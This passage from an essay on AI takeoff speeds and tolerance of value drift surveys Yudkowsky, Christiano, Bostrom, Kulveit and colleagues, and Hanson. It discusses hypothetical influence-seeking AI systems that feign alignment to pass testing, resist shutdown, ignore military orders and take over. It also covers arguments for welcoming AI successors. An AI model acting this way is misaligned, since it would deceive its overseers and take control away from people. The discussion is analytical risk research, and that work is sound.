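A proof of this kind would preserve bad goals as faithfully as good ones, so somebody still has to decide what goals the AI should have. Yudkowsky insisted that programmers should not build in their own favourite ideas, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. In his 2004 paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he had proposed instead that the AI should, roughly, work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree.

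*What I Think, If Not Why* describes the procedure more technically, in terms of reflective equilibrium, the philosopher's term for the state someone reaches when she has revised her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they no longer conflict. The first AI's goal is mainly a method for finding goals. The AI would consider the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species together, then replace its own code with whatever new code had the most coherent support among them.

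For example, a person might see nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive because she believes they feel nothing. An AI that copied her present values would boil them too, but one that acted on what she would want after learning that lobsters suffer probably wouldn't.

Yudkowsky did not want to preserve the morality of 2008. In a post of 12 December about cryonics (freezing people after legal death in the hope of reviving them), he wrote that people had once accepted slavery and the deaths of infants as facts of life, and no longer did. He thought psychology had changed as well as living standards, and he plainly approved of the change. He hoped that people in future would stop accepting death itself.

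Yudkowsky cares much more about where a change comes from than about its size. Coherent extrapolated volition permits any change that people would endorse on reflection, but rules out changes that happen because a rewrite made software run faster. A civilisation that followed the procedure for a thousand years might end up further from present-day values than one run by an AI that had drifted slightly, but he would still prefer the first. In his answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he said he saw no particular reason why machine minds should serve biological ones for ever. But he thought that to get a diverse, cosmopolitan civilisation, people might have to build the first sufficiently advanced AI with goals that specified that result.

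He also guessed that the procedure would produce a superintelligence that set up a world with better rules, faded into the background like a law of nature, and finally disappeared when nobody needed it. He called himself strongly individualistic and said that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. But he believed he was barred from programming this preference into the AI, for the same reason that a socialist would be barred from programming in socialism.

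Hanson was not persuaded. He wrote that you can love Suzy or love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, and either way the love is your own. He said Yudkowsky wanted to put the world under the control of a process Yudkowsky had chosen, and that many people would regard the attempt as an act of war against them, even if the process was superior. Yudkowsky replied that someone who splits a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, even though both are doing what they want.

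The reply works as a defence of what the AI would aim for, but Hanson was complaining about who gets to decide. Someone who divides a pie fairly still controls the division, and the others may not have agreed to that. The procedure also picks whatever has the most coherent support, which may not be much. If people's values would diverge as they reflected, the winning code might have the backing of only a small minority, or might do very little.

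### What Yudkowsky wanted before 2002

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever followed. In *Sites*, the message announcing the essay to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1996) summed up the essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

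The essay's best-known passage is an early version of the calculation about ever-faster chip designers that he later offered Hanson, except that the first doubling takes two years instead of eighteen months. In 2008 he presented the calculation as an unrealistic illustration, but in one version of the essay he used it to work out a date of 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a more careful forecast in *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to Max More, a transhumanist writer who thought that AI might reach human level and then stay near it for some time. Yudkowsky already described self-improvement as a loop, between an AI's intelligence and the efficiency of its code, that either stalls or runs away.

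He expected an AI to get stuck for a while because it did not understand its own architecture, and then to break through in "a sharp snap upwards, rather than a steady increase". Its rise would begin below human level, pass it rapidly and stop only when the AI could build physical infrastructure very fast. He conceded several times that More could be right, and thought an AI with too little computing power might stay at human level for as long as ten years.

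The early forecast is less explicit about locality. Yudkowsky wrote about one AI at a time, spreading across the internet and designing new technology, and hardly discussed rivals. He left open whether there would be more than one agent after the Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) rejected the idea that the first *group* to develop the technology would rule the universe while everyone else lost out. His reason was that the AI would be so powerful that differences between groups of humans would be irrelevant to it, and he assumed that nobody would be able to resist it.

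His view of the goals an AI would have was quite different from his later one. In 1998 he thought that an AI would begin with provisional goals and eventually discover the right ones, because "questions of morality are questions of truth". He expected any arbitrary goals that people had given the AI to drop out sooner or later, because they had no deep justification and would have to survive every stage of the AI's rebuilding of itself. Nothing would bring them back. He gave an 85% chance that beyond some level of intelligence the rational goals were *certain* to prevail, and thought they would almost certainly prevail in any case.

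This is nearly the same process that frightened Yudkowsky in 2008. In both accounts, an AI repeatedly rewrites itself and loses some of its original goals. The younger Yudkowsky thought this filtered out errors. In 1998 he warned that trying to make an AI keep goals that humans had programmed into it was "incredibly dangerous".

He also did not assume that people would survive. He wrote that we would be dead if superintelligences needed our atoms and did not consider us valuable, and that he had no idea whether this would happen. In *The Singularitarian Principles* he considered a "Shiva-Singularity", in which any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, and thought that everyone could perhaps adopt even this as a common goal. Dying while bringing a superior mind into existence seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. He much preferred a future in which everyone could keep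 growing forever, but refused to hope for it if it went against the ultimate good.

He wanted to hurry partly because about 150,000 people were dying every day. He also expected nanotechnology to lead to a very short and very destructive war, so people would face either a superweapon or a superintelligence first, and he thought a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. His third reason was moral progress. He wrote that practically everyone in the past, including himself five years earlier, had been wrong about the deepest questions, and he expected that as much again was still undiscovered. Someone who believes this has little reason to make a wiser mind obey the opinions of the year 2000.

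Yudkowsky also acted on these views. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to bring the Singularity about and proposed an institution to do the work. The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, was founded in July 2000.

So he was highly tolerant of drift, but almost entirely because he believed a superintelligence would be too intelligent to want a universe full of pointless machinery. He did not think such a universe would be acceptable.

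### How he changed his mind

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of posts in 2008, a few months before the main debate with Hanson. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructed the argument he had used in 1997. Suppose there is a probability *m* that life has a meaning. If it has none, every act is worth zero. The advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is then

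*m* · (*U*_build − *U*_not),

where both values assume that life does have a meaning. Whatever *m* is, as long as it is above zero, it cannot change which option is better, so we may as well act as if life is meaningful. Humans have failed for thousands of years to discover what the meaning is, so we need a superintelligence to find it. Anyone who objects that the superintelligence would wipe us out must believe either that wiping us out is right, in which case it should, or that nothing is right, in which case the objection has no force.

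The last step leaves out the possibility that wiping us out is wrong and the AI does it anyway. The young Yudkowsky did not consider this because he assumed that any mind that understands what people mean by "right" must be compelled by it. By 2008 he thought an AI could know everything about human morality and be no more moved by it than we are by the preferences of termites.

Yudkowsky took about five years to reach that view, and his advice stayed the same for most of that time. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalled that in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about whether nanotechnology would favour attackers, he noticed for the first time that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He concluded that people should develop AI as fast as possible, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to do this for a different reason.

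By April 2001, when Eliezer Yudkowsky last revised *The Singularitarian Principles*, he had begun to write about Friendly AI. He recalled once being sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness to us. The revised version kept the advice to go as fast as possible.

He changed his mind in late 2002. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997 and saw what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. Even after he began to take Friendly AI seriously, he wrote, he had not emotionally believed that it could fail. He had thought that if humanity survived long enough to build a superintelligence, the result would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He now decided he had to stop and admit he was not ready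 to write code. He credited the change to a better understanding of optimisation, the process by which a mind searches for ways to reach its goals, whatever they are.

He also mentions a change in what he valued. In *Not Taking Over the World*, written during the debate, he recalled that in his "reckless youth" he had thought it might be good to upgrade oneself at once to the highest intelligence the available hardware allowed. Then he imagined having infinite computing power and concluded that, since he could keep enlarging himself without end, more intelligence could not be the purpose of life. He then began to ask how quickly a mind should grow if it was to live well. He does not connect this change with the decision to stop.

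Yudkowsky wrote that memory is fallible and that he did not trust his own reconstruction, and he asked people not to make him read his old writings because it was too painful. Those writings mostly support his account. They are more tentative than his descriptions of his younger self suggest, and they discuss human extinction openly, but his 1998 writing contains the central belief that a superintelligence would find the right goals, much as he remembered it.

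Yudkowsky's forecast changed very little. In both 1998 and 2008 he expected an AI to reach a critical point at or below human ability, improve itself abruptly and acquire nanotechnology, leaving nobody able to oppose it. By 2008 he had a better argument for locality and was less interested in giving dates. The critical essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives evidence that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. That may be a good reason to doubt the predictions, but it fits the impression that he still expected sudden, enormous change after he lost his optimism. He never attributes the reversal to a new view about takeoff speed in his accounts of it.

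Yudkowsky has therefore held both attitudes with roughly the same forecast, and gave opposite advice based on it. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it makes it hard to argue that expecting a sudden takeoff makes people intolerant of drift, since he expected one for six years while recommending that everybody hurry.

Once Yudkowsky's attitude had changed, he no longer saw being first as valuable in itself. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that solving Friendly AI would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Vladimir Nesov replied that there was no point in building powerful AI sooner without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome. Yudkowsky said that people had to stop thinking about their rivals to see what solving the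 problem required.

Carl Shulman's comment was more moderate than Nesov's, and I think closer to the truth. He wrote that it is not necessarily a mistake to cut back on precautions because a rival is even more reckless, though people tend to use the argument in a biased way. In a hypothetical race, a careful team has a 10% chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 50% chance of building a good AI. If the team hurries, its chance of finishing first rises to 60%, but its chance of building a good AI if it wins falls to 10%. If its rivals finish first, they have a 1% chance of building a good AI. The overall chance of a good AI is then 5.9% if the team is careful and 6.4% if it hurries, so even someone who considers every drifted future worthless may have a reason to rush.

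### Others who welcome AI successors

In academic philosophy, Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) offers a more cautious version of the young Yudkowsky's hope. Petersen begins with Bostrom's version of the runaway self-improvement story, which he considers "worth taking very seriously", but argues that things may not be as bad as Bostrom suggests. If a superintelligence has to learn complicated goals, it has to reason about what its goals are, and that reasoning might turn out to be ethical. Petersen does not predict a sudden takeoff, but he shows how someone could grant one and still be fairly hopeful about the values that emerged.

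Other writers go further and say people should welcome artificial successors. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if artificial creatures would have much better lives than our descendants, and we would lose comparatively little, we would have strong moral reason to let them replace us. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that succession to digital or augmented beings was inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time.

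Neither argument depends on a sudden takeoff. Shiller's is about which lives are better, and Sutton's would be no weaker if the process took two centuries. This evidence therefore doesn't make either man an example of fast takeoff with high tolerance, though people might easily think it does because both sound untroubled by the idea of AIs in charge.

Their tolerance may also be conditional. Daniel Faggella, who writes and organises events about what should come after humanity, uses the phrase "worthy successor" for a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it determine the future. Consciousness is one of the traits he looks for. Someone with this standard can accept the loss of nearly every human custom and preference, but would regard a takeover by an unconscious machine as a disaster. If takeoff is sudden, there may be no time to find out whether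 the machine is conscious.

Yudkowsky put a similar point to Hanson in *Not Taking Over the World*, asking him to imagine builders who understood consciousness well enough to guarantee that their AI had none. Those builders could not excuse themselves by saying that humanity had passed on the torch, because no conscious being would have received it. On this question Yudkowsky is closer to Faggella than their reputations suggest, since he doesn't object to new minds with lives worth living.

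The essay *Varieties of Doom* separates what people call AI doom into seven layers, beginning with the feeling that the familiar social world is ending, and treats them as morally distinct. Its author declines to give a single public probability of doom, at least without first explaining the layers. This seems sensible, because someone who gives a 50% chance that AIs will replace us hasn't said whether she expects anyone to enjoy life afterward.

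## Slow takeoff with low tolerance of value drift: Paul Christiano and others

Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year doubling test for slow takeoff, expects takeoff to last for years. He thinks it could still end with humans permanently losing control, even though a takeoff that long should give people time to notice that AI systems have the wrong goals and to correct them. Christiano ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team and had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast.

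### What a slower takeoff changes

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in 2018. A somewhat worse version of something is usually easier to build, so he expected a somewhat worse version of any very powerful AI to arrive first. He thought this version would have almost as large an effect, so he expected weaker systems to transform the world first. He thought most of the history of technology fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

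Christiano considered chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden takeoff. Their brains are much like ours, yet they have built nothing comparable to human technology. If an AI just short of human ability were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and takeoff would probably be sudden. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas developers will try to make every AI useful, including those short of human ability.

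In 2021, Yudkowsky rejected this argument's inference that a slightly less capable AI would have only a slightly smaller effect. He wrote that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing will wait, while one that can hide everything will strike. A small difference in ability could therefore have an enormous effect on events.

If Christiano is right, people will make their most important decisions about AI in a world that is already changing wildly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that this would give people time to prepare, because everyone could see that something frightening was happening before it became catastrophic. Christiano expected researchers to use that time to try different approaches to safety, and policymakers to understand the problem and respond. But he thought the whole process would take only a few years, and that people could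 easily fail unless they prepared in advance.

A commenter pointed out that in a slow takeoff, a safe AI may have to compete with unsafe AIs that people already use, and stay safe while doing so. In a fast takeoff, it only has to stop humans from building an unsafe one. Christiano agreed that neither scenario was strictly easier. He was also wary of preparing a separate plan for each, since the real world will be messier than either and both plans might fail. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly concludes that a slow takeoff seems more likely to go well overall but is not unambiguously safer.

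### Goals that are easy to measure

A year later, in *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described how things might go wrong during those years if nobody solved intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. His account has two parts, one about proxies and the other about systems that seek influence. He thought failure would probably not involve one malicious system that surprised its makers and quickly overpowered everyone.

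The part about proxies begins by comparing two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages, see which ones work and send more like them. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants has no such test, and has to understand what she is doing and why it should help. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so it will improve the first kind of work much more than the second.

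People will therefore give AI systems goals that they can measure and that roughly track what they want. A police force might reward its systems for reducing complaints and for making people report that they feel safe. At first, preventing crime may be the easiest way to improve those numbers. But if an hour of a system's effort can either prevent one crime or conceal two, a system scored on recorded crime will conceal crimes. Officials will notice and change the measure, and Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while. Eventually the arrangement will become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about it, so they will use trial and error for the repairs too, with another proxy as the goal. By then any large reform will have to overcome millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

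In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People will get richer for a while. Some countries may slow down, but they will fall behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals will disagree in good faith about whether the machines' purposes are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. By the time civilisation spreads to the stars, present human values will be one fairly weak influence among many.

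This is value drift on the scale of a civilisation. The values that shape the future change because control passes from people to AI systems, even if people still want what they always wanted and each system keeps the proxy it started with.

### Systems that seek influence

In the second part of the story, training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well once it understands its situation, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to get influence. The score alone doesn't distinguish it from a policy that shares the trainers' goals.

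Christiano did not know how often influence-seeking policies would appear. One reason to expect them often is that many goals make influence useful, and few of those goals match what the trainers intended. On the other hand, training changes policies gradually, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it was clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have them. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would emerge by default. He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would emerge almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

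Testing can make the problem worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of systems seek influence, and that each round of testing passes 90% of the honest systems but 99% of the influence-seekers, because they take more trouble to look good. After twenty rounds, influence-seekers will make up about 26% of the remaining systems. Once the systems can outthink their human testers, people will have to automate the testing, and the automated testers may also seek influence.

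In Christiano's account, these systems are useful for years, earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a police system resists being shut down. People deal with the small failures, and if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized one that would have alarmed them.

At some point society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Until then the systems behaved well because it brought them influence, but now they can gain more from the aftermath of a collapse. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might cause the first failures. Other systems would then face conditions unlike any in their training, and fail too. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". It might look like an ordinary disaster, except that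 afterwards the world would contain powerful influence-seeking systems that nobody could remove. It could also happen quietly, if generals gave an order and their automated forces ignored it.

A slow takeoff can end in a sudden loss of control. Takeoff speed describes how fast AI's abilities grow, and people might keep control through most of that growth and then lose it within days.

### Business as usual

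Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about AI risk, replied with a list of other ways AI could ruin the future, including the sudden takeover that Christiano had set aside. Christiano answered that it was particularly important to understand failure in a more "business as usual" scenario, because people could then separate their doubts that any risk exists from their doubts about things that would make it worse, such as a fast takeoff, a war or general inattention.

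Christiano showed that rejecting foom does not justify rejecting the case for AI risk, although many people had rejected it for that reason. Someone who thinks foom is absurd still has to explain why the proxies will hold up or why training won't produce influence-seekers. But he also wrote that faster progress would make both problems worse, and that in a fast enough takeoff much the same problems would occur inside one laboratory instead of across the world.

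His calm tone misled some readers. In the comments, Carl Shulman complained that a Vox article about the essay seemed to assume that robot armies would never seize control. Christiano agreed that the article was wrong about the influence-seekers, and said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. In the story about proxies, he thought developers could probably build systems that avoided killing people in the short term, but he expected a takeover by force perhaps a year or so later, because everything would be changing so quickly by then. He conceded that the whimper might seem quite brief to an onlooker.

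In the same exchange, he said his median outcome was that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. His stories describe the failures he considered most likely if they don't. Because he was fairly optimistic, he expected those failures to be near misses.

Shulman doubted that the world could stay in such an intermediate state. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the manipulation, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would soon lose nearly everything. This is a serious objection to the whimper, which requires AI that nobody feels the need to get rid of but that is too flawed for anyone to fix.

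About two years later, Christiano thought people might keep trying and failing to solve alignment, because change would accelerate so much that serious investment might begin only five or ten years before the end. He also accepted that the whimper might eventually become abrupt. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he thought the world would more likely take years than decades to go from feeling large effects from AI to being unrecognisable, and might take only months.

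### How much drift Christiano would accept

Christiano's fears may not depend on a low tolerance of value drift. If influence-seeking systems seize the world's armies, people may lose their property and their lives, which even someone who tolerates a lot of drift has good reason to fear. His scenario about proxies depends more on attitudes to drift. It includes deception and extortion, which almost anyone would dislike, but it ends with human values having little influence on the future. Someone who tolerates drift might want to know what the stronger influences are like before judging how bad that is.

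Christiano had asked the same question in a 2018 essay about when it would be good for an unaligned AI to control the future. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth more than 0.9.

He argued that some unaligned AIs would pass this test. His example, which he admitted was implausible and rather crazy, was a computer simulation of life on Earth that runs until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. Its creators then show the simulated people the real world and give them control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and receive another, and all would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new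 world without giving up their own, so the creators would have to check that the simulated people would make the same offer in their place. He also appealed to the golden rule. If we would want aliens to treat us generously, we should be willing to do the same for them, and an unaligned AI might be in much the same position as an alien.

But Christiano distrusted the common feeling that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they do. He wrote that people who feel this way are thinking of AIs as children, and that corporations are just as good a comparison. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe maximising something like profit, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything. He also worried that companies would learn to make AIs that seem sympathetic, so that anyone who objected to giving them power would look like a monster. An AI may deserve kind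 treatment because it is conscious, yet have preferences that would waste the universe. He thought the preferences mattered more for the long-run future.

Christiano guessed that letting unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by building it. He said he was very uncertain and that further thought could lower this figure to 0% or raise it above 90%. His guess roughly corresponds to a *v* of 0.25 in the earlier worked example about control and law. With the numbers used there, an adviser with that *v* favours control no matter how unlikely a local takeoff is. Christiano's guess puts him on the intolerant side, but much less firmly than Yudkowsky, because his range covers all three advisers in the table.

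His advice also depended on the figure less than one might expect. He wrote that even if people knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, they should strongly prefer an aligned one, because it would leave them free to think longer and hand over control later. Building a good successor was his backup plan in case alignment proved too difficult. Someone fairly tolerant of drift could accept this argument if she thought she might be mistaken.

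*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's essay and challenges the low values that many people give to futures with unaligned AIs. It suggests that they picture a machine filling the universe with paperclips, and assume that an AI will have alien or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to prevent it. If AIs trained on human work turn out to be more like us, a *v* of 0.25 may be too low. This disagreement is about what the AIs will be like rather than about morality.

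### Competition that removes what we value

The failures Christiano describes begin with AI systems that don't do what people want. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) had already described a slow catastrophe that could happen even if every choice suited the person who made it. He set aside sudden disasters and considered what continued competition might do to intelligent life, drawing on Hanson's work on the economics of brain emulations.

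In one of Bostrom's scenarios, ems (he calls them uploads) find that they can buy mental abilities more cheaply than they can maintain them. An em that rents arithmetic from a specialist firm no longer needs to know any. Others rent their language, and finally their judgment about how to run their lives. More efficient rivals outcompete those who prefer to do their own thinking. The result might be a brilliant and wealthy society made of modules, none of which is conscious. In another scenario the workers remain conscious, but constant dull labour has driven out love, humour, games and art.

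Bostrom argued that the last two centuries of progress are weak evidence against such outcomes. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population. That depends on people having far fewer children than they could afford, and on children taking years to grow up. An em can make copies of itself that are already adults. If the number of ems doubles every week while the economy doubles every month, then after twelve weeks there are about 4,000 times as many ems and about seven times as much output, so average income has fallen by a factor of about 600. At that point, an em that spends time on anything except work may not be able to pay for its hardware.

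He considered the hopeful idea that art and play might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. But many such displays serve to attract mates, and ems don't need mates to reproduce. They could also pay an auditor to inspect their minds, which might take fewer resources than writing poetry. Showing off can also take unpleasant forms, such as gang violence.

Minds that care about more than efficiency could lose the competition without dying out. Suppose they own 99% of all wealth and spend some of it on enjoyment, so that their holdings grow by 2% a year, while the wealth of minds that only work grows by 3%. After a thousand years, the first group would be about 400 million times richer but would own only 0.6% of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other 99.4% could have supported lives worth living. Someone who cares about the number of good lives,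 and not their share of the universe, might be delighted.

Bostrom's remedy was a singleton, an authority without competitors. If one country taxed outsourcing and subsidised play, it would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would continue among countries instead of individuals. Only a singleton could maintain such a policy indefinitely. It might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone accepted and enforced, and it could leave most of daily life alone. Preventing unwanted kinds of mind from arising would not be enough, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure.

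His conclusion was conditional, because he claimed only that we had no strong reason to think competition wouldn't destroy what we value, not that it would. He also warned that a singleton might become a permanent global tyranny, and left open what people should do about it now.

Bostrom had no objection to machines replacing biological humans, as long as they were conscious and had lives worth living. He could therefore tolerate a great deal of change, but not the particular changes he thought competition might favour. The danger he described depends on there being many competitors and no one in charge. It could take thousands of years to develop, or very little time if ems copied themselves quickly. A local takeoff could prevent it, because the winner could become a singleton. Someone who shared Bostrom's worry and trusted the likely winner might therefore welcome a local takeoff.

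### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus on present-day institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that small improvements in AI could permanently deprive humans of the ability to command resources or influence events, without a sudden jump in ability or AIs plotting together.

Economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike, boycott and complain. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these institutions cannot function without human work and cooperation. This has been true of every known society, so it is easy to overlook. AI that does the work better and more cheaply would end this dependence on people. It would also weaken the more visible forms of influence, since a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the workers.

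In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of output. Firms mostly make what people want because people earn money by working and then spend it. If the money stopped going to workers, production would gradually shift to whatever the new recipients wanted. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so years of rising pay would offer little reassurance.

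Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate people and grant them rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also become less answerable, and automated police would never refuse to fire on a crowd. In culture, an ideology that destroys the people who hold it has usually died out with them, but that limit would disappear if AIs could keep the ideology going and spread it.

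Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on these institutions to keep one another in check may only move the problem. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now rely on a state that no longer needs them. If they try to control the state by voting, the outcome will depend on a culture that AIs increasingly shape.

Their claim goes further than Christiano's, because both parts of his story assume that intent alignment has failed. They think society could drift away from human interests even if every AI faithfully followed its instructions. For example, a thousand companies might each have an AI adviser that honestly serves the owners. Each adviser recommends replacing staff and lobbying for lighter regulation, because competitors are doing so. Together, the advisers make most people unnecessary while doing what the owners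 asked.

Shulman's objection to Christiano is even more troublesome here. If people had AIs that really did what they wanted, they could ask those AIs to warn them of the danger and help negotiate a way out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people who resist the pressure to automate will lose out to those who don't, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence the rules. The disagreement is partly about whether well-aligned AI would help people cooperate more than it would help them compete, and nobody has much evidence about this yet. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

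How bad disempowerment would be depends on how far it goes. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AIs outbid them, and a reader could find that terrible whatever their attitude to value drift. In relative disempowerment, people may live at least as well as they do now, while most of the economy serves goals that have nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential. They judge it by what humans can no longer do, so a reader with a high tolerance of drift would also want to know whether the AIs' projects were valuable in themselves. Even Kulveit and colleagues are less certain about culture, and write that a world in which AIs produce most art and entertainment for people is "not obviously bad in and of itself", though people would have less power to stop it from getting worse.

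### Replies to the argument

Some researchers have added gradual disempowerment to their lists of risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and involving many agents, and describes a chain of events in which AI comes into wide use, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late in the chain, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. This chain is easier to analyse than the original argument, but it leaves out the case in which people have plenty of money and no influence. A basic income would solve the problem the paper describes, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that it would make people dependent on the state.

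*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) makes the most direct criticism, examining their scenario alongside a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and society as something it acts on. He argues that feedback in both scenarios only makes things worse. Job losses weaken workers, which leads to more job losses, but nobody becomes angry enough to reverse the trend. He considers this implausible because people respond to what they believe is happening and often organise against it.

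He gives the example of a bank run, in which depositors wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail, withdraw their money, and cause it to fail. Beliefs about AI could likewise change events before the technology does. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity soon. A country might ban automation in whole industries, or a mass movement might split a society in two, while AI itself was still improving steadily. He concludes that the future could branch or reverse in many more ways than the gradual scenarios allow.

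Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* contains little about political conflict, and a forecast that leaves it out is probably too confident about how events will unfold. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they argue that AI would weaken every means of resistance, including strikes, elections and revolt. Examples of people resisting earlier technologies are not enough to answer this argument, because those people were still needed as workers and soldiers. Timing matters more, since a backlash could succeed while employers and armies still need people but might not twenty years later.

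## Slow takeoff with high tolerance of value drift: Robin Hanson

Kulveit and colleagues fear that economies and governments will stop serving people once those institutions no longer need human work. Hanson has argued since 2008 that the law could keep protecting people nobody needs, because AIs will depend on the same law to deal with one another. He is also unusually relaxed about how much later minds may differ from us. This makes him the best-known example of slow takeoff combined with high tolerance of value drift, though "slow" fits only loosely, because he expected a quick transition that many parties would go through together.

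### Law among strangers

In "Wrapping Up", Hanson started from how people cooperate now. Evolution gave humans ways of bonding with a partner or a small group, but these help little among millions of strangers. He thought strangers keep the peace anyway because they dislike risk, they mostly want the same resources and a fight would destroy those resources, and courts and property law let them make deals that benefit both sides. He wrote that he raises his own children because they share his values, and teaches other people's children for pay.

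He forecast on the same basis that ems would not kill humans and take their property, whether or not they cared about humans. Doing so would put at risk the courts and contracts that ems would need to settle disputes with each other. When Yudkowsky objected that AIs could simply agree to leave humans out, Hanson answered that it is "far from easy" to exterminate one group while keeping the institutions intact. Two days later, in "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", he added that economists understand quite well how wholly selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures might spend somewhat more on policing, but they could still run a global economy.

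Hanson thought nobody would enforce a legal system that granted most future income to a few "ancients", the survivors of an earlier age. He expected future societies to enforce more limited rights, such as ownership of land or sunlight, which would give the ancients a tiny share. Even a tiny share could be plenty. If the economy doubled every month, it would double thirty times in two and a half years, and humans who kept a thousandth of 1% of world income would then receive about 10,000 times today's world income.

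But if future societies can set aside claims they consider excessive, they can cancel one owner's rights without alarming the others. It isn't clear why they would do this only to owners with large claims.

In 2009 Hanson described asking his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want. Most wanted stupid, short-lived robots that would stay below them in status. He thought this made as little sense as wanting stupid immigrants. He argued that someone who had to move abroad would look for a country where she could earn a living, buy what she likes and be safe from thieves, and would hardly choose it by how its people answer surveys about values. He wrote that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, we should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once they far surpass us, he thought, we will be more like pensioners choosing where to retire, and will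 mainly need them to respect our savings.

*Seek Peace, Not Values* (Hanson, 2010) made the case again in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster by the standard of our own values. Hanson thought people had the same reasons to fear robots as to fear foreigners. One is an inherited fear of strangers, which made sense before trade and treaties but is a poor guide now. Another is that rich foreigners may outbid us for scarce things such as houses with a sea view, though this gets worse the more their tastes resemble ours. Foreigners may also attack or rob us. Hanson thought nations had learned to prevent this mostly by making commitments and monitoring one another, and that similar values contributed little.

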